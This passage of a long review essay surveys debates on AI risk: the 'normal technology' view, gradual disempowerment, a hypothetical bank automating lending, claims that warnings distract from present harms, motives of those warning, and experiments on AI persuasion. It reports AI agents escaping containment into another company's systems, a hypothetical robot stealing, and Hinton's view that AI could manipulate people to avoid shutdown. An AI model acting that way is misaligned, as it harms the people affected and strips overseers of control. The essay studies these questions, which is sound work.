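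They forecast that a growing share of human work will consist of this kind of control, along with specifying exactly what the AI should do. Something similar has happened before. Most jobs once involved manual labour, and many factory workers now monitor machines, check quality and deal with breakdowns. Truck drivers already inspect the vehicle, secure the load and talk to customers, and these tasks are harder to automate than motorway driving.

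Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to bring about most of this control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their best evidence comes from the self-driving car industry. Waymo was cautious and came to lead the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

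Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning to answer the paperclip maximiser. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible steals them, they argue, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. That answer works better for a clumsy machine than for the one Carlsmith described, which behaves properly until defiance is worth the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it.

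Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own optimism about markets. Competition from TikTok pushed rival companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Researchers still dispute what harm these algorithms have done, whereas a car crash has a clear date, victim and manufacturer. A gradual loss of control over AI would probably resemble the social media case more than a car crash. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces may have the strongest reasons to delegate decisions to AI.

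### Resilience or restriction

Because of their doubts about prediction, they favour resilience, which means that a society prepares in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. This includes better cybersecurity, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and making AI widely available to defenders. They reject nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, and that if everyone depended on a handful of models, one flaw or theft could affect them all.

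"AI as Normal Technology" admits that policies to make society resilient can conflict with policies to contain AI. Releasing models openly makes society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. The paper recommends releasing models openly for now and being ready to change course. This is reasonable if warning signs come early enough, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

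In May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but thought the dangers of AI justified extraordinary government action. They answered that such action usually restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what criminals might do, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military force, and was feasible only because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption therefore offers no protection against misuse, and their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They blamed paralysis in the US federal government for its failure to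 invest in resilience, and warned that it might end up with the harsher measures because it had not prepared.

In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the AI as Normal Technology framework was correct and useful "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He did not think any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. But by September Amodei was calling for a slowdown, largely because he thought AI had begun to speed up its own development.

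*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), published two days after Amodei's essay, offered "a middle ground" on the summer's incidents between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which had largely treated them as a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay had already argued that the main defence against a misaligned system should lie outside the model, in better-protected infrastructure. The incidents support that advice, since OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and into another company's systems. They also count against some of Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism, because a leading AI company failed to contain its agents despite having every reason to.

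### Checkpoints and human frailty

Other sceptics make a simpler case for human control. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two of their arguments from newspapers and magazines.

One argument is that people will have many chances to intervene. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent and tamperproof computer was "don't build one". In 2023 Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would preserve humanity because it would depend on people for electricity and chips, as people depend on plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off if an AI tried to kill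 them. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious users.

Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the first checkpoint, whether to build it at all, is more promising. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate to prevent it. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading laboratory agreed to the 2023 call for a pause.

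Their verdict on the later checkpoints comes partly from the definition, because a machine that outperforms people at practically everything will also outperform them at avoiding capture. The checkpoints may work much better against systems that are very good at only some things, and people will presumably have to deal with those first.

The other argument is that the real problem is human frailty, such as ignorance, recklessness, selfishness and the failings of companies and regulators. It runs as follows:

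1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if human frailty plays a part.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So they need not devote much effort to scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that better human conduct would prevent many serious harms, but they reject the conclusion that people should work on human frailties instead of extreme scenarios. People can work on both, and they may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which frailties matter most. The first premise, that the danger comes from human frailty, is also doubtful. Several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. If a defender calls that frailty too, then every harm from technology is due to frailty and the premise is uninformative.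 Some frailties may also be incurable, since even leading experts can be badly wrong. Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be.

Both arguments assume that people who see a problem will be free to act on it. The most serious reply to the normal technology view is that they may not be, even without a superintelligence or especially foolish people.

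### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people to do the work, which is easy to miss because it has always been true. The wages people earn also give businesses such as cafés a reason to serve them. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending.

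If AI did most of the work better and more cheaply, that dependence would fade. Firms that insisted on human oversight would be slower and more expensive than firms that gave it up, and would lose investors to them. Countries that kept humans in charge of defence or economic planning would fear falling behind those that didn't. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon take, which would make replacing them with AI even more attractive. In this account, humanity could be disempowered even though nobody wants that, and even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

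Kulveit and colleagues take their main historical evidence from rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources rather than from taxing their citizens. Such governments have less need to listen to their people, and the same might be true of a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to shoot, but automated security forces would remove that check.

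One objection is that people would notice the process and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the remedies tend to undermine one another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, for example, it protects people from poverty but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. At the extreme, people could lose access to land and energy that AI-run businesses use more profitably, and might even die out.

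This makes slow adoption, the main safeguard in the normal technology view, less protective. Slow adoption gives people time to respond to a problem they can see, but if each step is profitable and does no visible harm, they may just use that time to take more steps.

Several steps in this argument are uncertain, though. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence, because they vote. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil and it still taxes wages. These cases suggest that strong institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them, at least for some decades. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A serious accident or a political backlash might interrupt it. Narayanan and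 Kapoor also worry about inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy, and think these dangers matter more than a rogue superintelligence, but they doubt that these harms would add up to an existential catastrophe.

### A bank hands over its lending

An imaginary bank shows how the pressure works. It employs 50 loan officers, who each decide ten small-business applications a day. The bank buys an AI system that recommends whether to lend. At first the officers read each file and sometimes overrule the recommendation.

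Then a rival starts answering applications within minutes. To keep up, the bank asks each officer to handle 60 files a day, which leaves eight minutes per file. The officers now approve nearly everything the system recommends, because they have no time to do anything else. Sridharan, a corporate adviser, describes their position in *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a September 2026 column in The Indian Express. He warns that "human in the loop" can become a reassuring phrase, and that a person may stay legally responsible for decisions but have little real control over them.

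The bank's records show that the system's choices lose less money than the officers' corrections, so the bank lets it decide and keeps five people to check samples and handle complaints. No one has made a foolish decision so far, and customers are happy with the speed.

Two years later, a manager suspects that the system is lending to businesses that would all fail together if interest rates rose. She thinks there is a 10% chance that she is right, in which case the bank will lose £5 million, so the expected loss is £500,000. If the 50 officers still worked there, going back to human decisions would cost perhaps £100,000 in overtime, and she would do it. Without them, the bank would have to stop lending for weeks while it hired and trained new staff, at a cost of £2 million. She still has the authority and the means to switch the system off, but she leaves it running because stopping it would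 cost more than the expected loss.

Narayanan and Kapoor's methods could help her. The bank could keep a team of trained officers in reserve, rehearse the return to human decisions, and set an automatic limit on risky lending so that nobody needs the courage to act. These measures cost money every year, so a bank that pays for them alone is at a disadvantage. Regulators can remove that disadvantage by requiring the measures of every bank, much as they ended earlier races to the bottom in meatpacking and aviation. Such regulation is the strongest part of the normal technology view because it has often worked. That success is hardest to repeat where no regulator has authority over all the competitors, as between rival countries.

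The figures also leave out effects on people the bank isn't responsible for. If the system wrongly refused loans to sound businesses, most of the loss would fall on the applicants, so the manager would have even less reason to stop it. The bank still needs human customers, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the more serious change to come if most of its borrowers and depositors are eventually businesses run by AI.

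### What the two camps agree on

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a middle ground with AI 2027 was hard to find. Two months later, they and three of the writers of the AI 2027 scenario published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

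Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 authors agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed such systems within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor thus named a development that would show their view had failed, but they don't expect it because they think AI would have to learn from slow experience in the real world. The AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

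The joint essay set out a shared expectation that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. That expectation soon looked out of date. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues wrote in the Kapoor and Narayanan newsletter of "mounting evidence" that agents could work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. This isn't strong AGI, but it removes one practical reason to keep a person close by.

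Both camps wrote that nobody had solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They wanted independent audits and wanted governments to watch for any secret intelligence explosion. AI 2027 predicts that other forms of control will fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it treats alignment as essential, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other forms.

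They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, and gave data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions as extreme cases. People may not keep to such a rule when it puts them at a disadvantage. At Anthropic, one such technology company, AI already completes about a quarter of research work with only high-level supervision. People still run the company, and its staff can presumably take the work back, but doing so would slow them down in a race that their chief executive says no company can safely leave on its own. Bank lending is not on the list, so thousands of firms could delegate as the imaginary bank did without breaking the rule.

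## The objection that the warnings distract from present harms or serve their authors

Some sceptics think warnings about a future AI takeover draw attention away from those AI already harms, such as a business wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software. Many also suspect that those who warn do it for money or influence. The two objections need different evidence, though sceptics often make them together, because a warning's motive doesn't determine whether it distracts from more urgent problems.

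### People whom AI already harms

The complaint about distraction became prominent after the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023. The letter called for a six-month pause and cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models. The paper's authors included Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell (a different researcher from Melanie Mitchell). By 31 March they had replied through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023).

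They said the letter ignored three harms: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make products that profit a few, the spread of fake text and images, and the concentration of power in a small number of hands. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", because people who think of AI as a mind may blame the machine for what it does instead of the company that built it. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and a say for those affected, such as gig workers and people who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI outputs. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

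The reply was partly unfair to the letter. The drafters had recommended watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, which would help against the second harm on the list. The paper had proposed the same thing in 2021, as the reply noted.

In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise the editorial, the editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, appeals to a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. By that rule, calling a danger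 hypothetical isn't enough to dismiss it. The rule gives people a reason to look into the danger, but it doesn't determine how much time they should spend on it.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, describe people they think the debate overlooks. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a video of a theft. In February 2023 they held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours after a similar mistake, although she was eight months pregnant and the thief in the footage was visibly not pregnant. Williams and Woodruff are both black, as are most of the people known to have been misidentified this way. Bender and Hanna also describe teenagers whose classmates use AI apps to make fake nude pictures of them.

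Bender and Hanna contrast these cases with a US Senate forum on AI in late 2023. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking everyone for their p(doom), and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Attendees included Bengio, Russell and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and civil rights groups. Bender and Hanna call the language of p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios".

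Williams and Woodruff suffered an injustice, whatever one believes about the future of AI. Their cases show that present harms deserve attention, but not that the warnings have reduced that attention. Calling something a distraction also assumes that it matters less than whatever it displaces. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone would hardly call that a distraction. Bender and Hanna can call it one because they have already concluded that the danger is imaginary. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they compare chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers to any question. If they are right about that, the fear of takeover is mistaken whether or not it distracts anyone, so the complaint about distraction gives no separate reason to doubt the danger.

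### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, turn the complaint into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that those effects would distract people from the harm AI does today. To test the premises, they ask whether each effect happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

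| Alleged effect of the talk | Does it happen? | Does the talk cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence that it does; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry |
| Executives dominate debates on policy and call for self-regulation | They are prominent, but academics and civil society groups take part too | Executives probably owe their influence to the money and power they already had |
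| Companies turn the debate towards future risks | Limited evidence; Google publicly apologised for and withdrew a biased image generator in 2024 | Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping staff from reporting risks, which is a different strategy |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California passed laws on deepfakes, and President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs | California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk |

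They also reject the second premise, because attention is not always fixed. A newspaper reader who becomes frightened of AI may take more interest in all its effects. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and abusive material from training data helps with present harms, but someone worried about takeover might think it does little good. They conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

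Their case against the first effect is convincing, because ChatGPT attracted both investment and worry. The argument in the third row is weaker, because a company can stop its staff from speaking out and still talk publicly about the distant future. The heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The evidence in the fourth row is from 2023 and 2024, when few politicians took the idea of takeover seriously. By September 2026 members of Congress were proposing a ban on superintelligence and a law requiring kill switches, and the president had signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" with six companies. Those measures don't prove that politicians have neglected wrongful arrests, but Swoboda and colleagues could no longer cite politicians' lack of interest in future AI.

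### Testing distraction on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument experimentally in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online surveys between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited all participants through Prolific, a website that finds people for research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

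Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about present harms and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that all three groups would read the same style of writing. The researchers then compared how capable participants thought AI was of causing each danger or benefit, how likely they thought it was within ten years, and how great they thought its impact would be if it happened.

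The frightening headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument applied to these readers, their concern about present harms should have fallen. The next table gives the difference in that concern between those who read about existential risks and the control group.

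| Rating of present harms | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six figures is a fall, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of these would succeed by luck on average even if none were true, so they also calculated results that corrected for this. After the correction, the fall of 0.42 just missed the threshold, and the only clear change was the rise of 0.18. People in every group also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

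This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers care less about bias or misinformation. Hoes put the finding carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is less careful and cites the study as proof that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true".

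The experiment can't support that. Participants could rate every danger highly because they didn't have to choose between them, as a minister with money for one new inspectorate or an editor with one free page must. They also weren't in charge of anything, and they read only a few headlines, while legislators and their advisers have read years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but regards the effect on institutions, funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave documented harms out of view.

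The limited evidence about institutions is mixed. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the warnings had been widely reported, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on issues such as present harms. But at the British government's AI summit the same week, three of the four discussions about risk concerned extreme dangers, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms, which is reasonable if those bodies do deal with them. A proper test would track budgets, parliamentary time and news coverage over several years, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

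Some policies could serve both camps. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for talking about both kinds of harm. DAIR's demand that companies disclose how they build their models would help outsiders look for racial bias and for signs that a model deceives its testers. The conflict is sharper over who should decide what companies build. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic may learn a great deal about loss of control, but their work doesn't give a content moderator in Kenya a say in what the company builds.

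### What fear might be worth

A warning can also benefit the person who gives it. Sceptics suggest that it may advertise the product, attract investors, or lead to rules that hurt competitors.

The first two depend on the fact that warning of this danger can make the product sound more capable. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the risks of their products, so it would be strange for AI executives to exaggerate theirs. But a higher risk of cancer does not make a cigarette more appealing, whereas a machine that might outwit humanity sounds able to do ordinary work such as a company's accounts. Bender and Hanna write that such stories make the builders look "powerful—if not godlike". Complaints about present harms have the opposite effect, because a system that sends the police to the wrong house looks like a bad product.

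The third way is regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. In 2023 Altman suggested that the American government should license companies to train AI models. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* quotes Emad Mostaque, who then ran the smaller company Stability AI, as saying that licences "are a kinda moat". If, for example, a licence cost £5 million a year in audits and paperwork, a firm with £10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with £10 million would spend half.

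In October 2023 LeCun wrote on the social network X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting regulatory capture. Two years later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote there that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on what it requires. A licence requirement for everyone who trains a model would protect them. A rule focused on the largest models burdens the leaders most. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 was of this kind, and one of his reasons was that it could burden the state's AI companies. Amodei's proposal to pace development is harder to classify. It would restrain Anthropic, but if every company slowed down equally, the leaders would stay ahead.

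### Huang and LeCun in the autumn of 2026

After Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, the best-known accusation came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports an interview in which Huang called the warnings irresponsible and put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%. Huang said that fears spread by "the people who are doing it" made no sense to him, so those people must have ulterior reasons, though he admitted he did not know what they were. He also said that these people wanted relief from existing laws rather than new ones.

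Huang's inference is weak. He doesn't understand why someone would say something, so he concludes that they don't mean it, without considering that they might be mistaken. His point about existing laws is stronger. Amodei wanted the government to help competitors agree on a slower pace, and an exemption from competition law would be valuable to any large company. But in a later essay Amodei also asked for more regulation, proposing a law that would impose audits and speed limits.

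Two days after Hong's article, *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reported Huang's objection to Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang said. Hinton had largely agreed in August, when he called such figures a "wild guess". But Huang's own estimate of 0% had no more research behind it, and he expressed it with more certainty. Huang also argued that the warnings frighten young people out of going to college. That would be a real harm, and researchers could measure it, but Huang offered no figures.

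LeCun suspects that ideology drives the warnings more than commercial interest does. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused many people in AI safety of having "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. He called the movement "super toxic" and said that its followers inside AI laboratories suffer from paranoia. He also pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy when he made his estimate. Dario Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says that its staff hold a range of views.

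As with Cotra and Christiano, such ties make agreement weaker evidence, but they don't refute anyone's argument. LeCun's explanation also conflicts with Huang's. If Amodei is deluded, as LeCun says, he believes his own warnings and isn't inventing them for gain. LeCun also considers the warnings bad marketing, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that they sell the product. In the week after Coxon resigned, more Americans wanted to pause AI development than to continue it, which gives LeCun's view of the marketing some support.

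A mixture of belief and interest seems more likely to me than either pure fraud or pure conviction.

An executive can honestly believe that AI is dangerous and that his own company is the safest one to build it. Both beliefs are good for business, so he is unlikely to look hard for faults in them.

### Interests on every side

The critics have interests too. Nvidia supplies chips to much of the AI industry and has become the most valuable company in the world as demand for them has grown, so a slowdown in AI would cost Huang money. When LeCun complained of regulatory capture in 2023, he worked for Meta, which let anyone download its models and would have suffered under strict licensing. He now runs a company that competes with the makers of language models. Sacks made his career investing in technology firms. DAIR's stake is much smaller, but it relies on grants to study the harms it wants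 people to discuss.

Among those who warn, Musk perhaps has the most complicated interests. His foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute when he signed its call for a pause, and he announced his own AI company a few months later. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay. Disqualifying every speaker who has an interest would leave hardly anyone prominent in this debate.

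Some of the people giving warnings have much less to gain. Brauner and Chan note that more than 100 professors of AI signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Hinton and Coxon left their employers before speaking out. Academics do have incentives, since they want grants and attention, and Musk's $10 million in 2015 went to research on the danger. But an incentive to study a problem is weaker than a stake in a company's share price, and it doesn't explain why someone would resign.

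The fear also predates today's AI companies. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI products to sell, and Wiener's warning embarrassed a programmer at IBM. Today's executives therefore didn't invent the idea as publicity, though they could still be using it that way.

The hardest question for the executives is why they carry on developing AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) proposes a test: if industry leaders believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. None has done so. Their usual answer is that less careful rivals would take their place. That reason is coherent, but it also favours the most profitable course, so outsiders can't tell from it whether an executive is sincere. Actions that hurt a company's interests are more informative,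 and the executives' public warnings have already given Sanders quotations to use in his campaign for a ban on their main project.

### When a motive matters

Even if the people giving these warnings were proven to have a selfish motive, the warnings could still be true. A locksmith who warns of burglars wants to sell locks, but there may still be burglars. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suggest that people should consider a position most of the debate leaves out, that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool the public and AI may also kill everyone.

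Motives matter a great deal when the public has only a company's word, but much less when other people can check the reasoning. Anyone can look for a mistake in Russell's coffee robot argument or dispute Chan and colleagues' estimate of *r*, regardless of who pays these researchers. But Bender and Hanna complained in Scientific American that nobody could test OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 solving new problems, because the company would not disclose its training data. Anthropic's figure for how much of its research is now done by AI has the same problem. A sceptic may suspect that Anthropic exaggerates the figure to impress investors, and someone who fears a takeover may suspect that the company is hiding something worse. METR's assessment can't fully reassure either of them, because Anthropic kept much of the evidence out of the published version.

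A company preparing to sell shares has reason to exaggerate what its models can do and to play down how often they disobey, so its reports of disobedience deserve more trust than its reports of brilliance. But some reports contain both. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, it admitted an embarrassing failure and also told potential customers that its agents were very good at hacking. Readers can't separate the admission from the advertising by guessing at OpenAI's motives. They would need independent access to the records, which is close to what the "Stochastic Parrots" statement of March 2023 called for.

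## Whether AI can steer what people do by persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study than the other ways AI might come to decide what people do. Researchers can have a chatbot argue with thousands of people and measure what changes, but they can't safely stage the takeover of a power grid. The chatbots persuade well, although in the main experiments they did so because they had been told to.

### The warning about language

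The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the best-known version of the warning in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay The Economist published in April 2023. He argues that money, laws and religions exist because people believe stories about them, and that until now humans have made up all the stories. In his view, a machine that told stories better than most people do could reshape a society without using force.

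Harari describes two ways AI might steer people by persuasion. People may grow attached to an AI that seems to care about them, or they may come to rely on a single AI adviser as an "all-knowing oracle". As evidence for the first, he cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and lost his job over it. Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong about the chatbot, but asks what else people might do for an AI if one person would risk a well-paid job for it. He also notes that arguing with a bot is one-sided, because people can't persuade it but it can keep refining its message. The first rule he wants would require an AI to disclose that it is an AI.

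One engineer's case is weak evidence for a claim about civilisation. In many of Harari's examples, the AI also helps somebody win votes or sell products, which is misuse rather than loss of control. Hinton warns of something closer to an AI takeover. *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) reports that he told the American television programme 60 Minutes that AI systems "will be able to manipulate people" and so avoid being switched off, and that they will have read every novel and all of Machiavelli. According to Schwartz, in *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, Hinton thinks AI learns manipulation just by predicting the next word, because the documents on the web contain so much of it.

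### What a few minutes of conversation can change

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the ratings of people the chatbots tried to persuade moved 9.4 points further than the control group's. This figure measures movement on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

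The chatbots were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts. Telling a model to provide information made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Greater size helped modestly, and the researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Differences in the later stages of training mattered more, as two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart.

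Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective settings could move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

Opinions about well-known politicians were harder to shift. In a Nature study before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The largest average shift was about four points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports this shift among Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump bot, but Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report it among likely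 Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris bot. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both sets of experiments, called AI "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader about the average political issue". Neither set of experiments had compared AI with expert humans.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June 2026. They connected participants at random to a human or an AI, without telling them which, for a typed conversation about one of ten British policies. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

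The humans, apart from the ordinary participants, competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

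| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from one experiment, while the others pool several. When the researchers compared each group with the AI in its own experiment, the debaters' deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1 after coaching, but their own improvement could have been due to chance. Among participants who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

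The AI's advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made it write at a debater's length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This differs from Hinton's picture of a machine that has studied Machiavelli, because the AI won by saying more. An organisation worried about AI persuading its staff could presumably reduce that advantage by limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages.

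All of this happened in writing and between strangers. A person might do better face to face, or with someone who already trusts them.

### From opinions to actions

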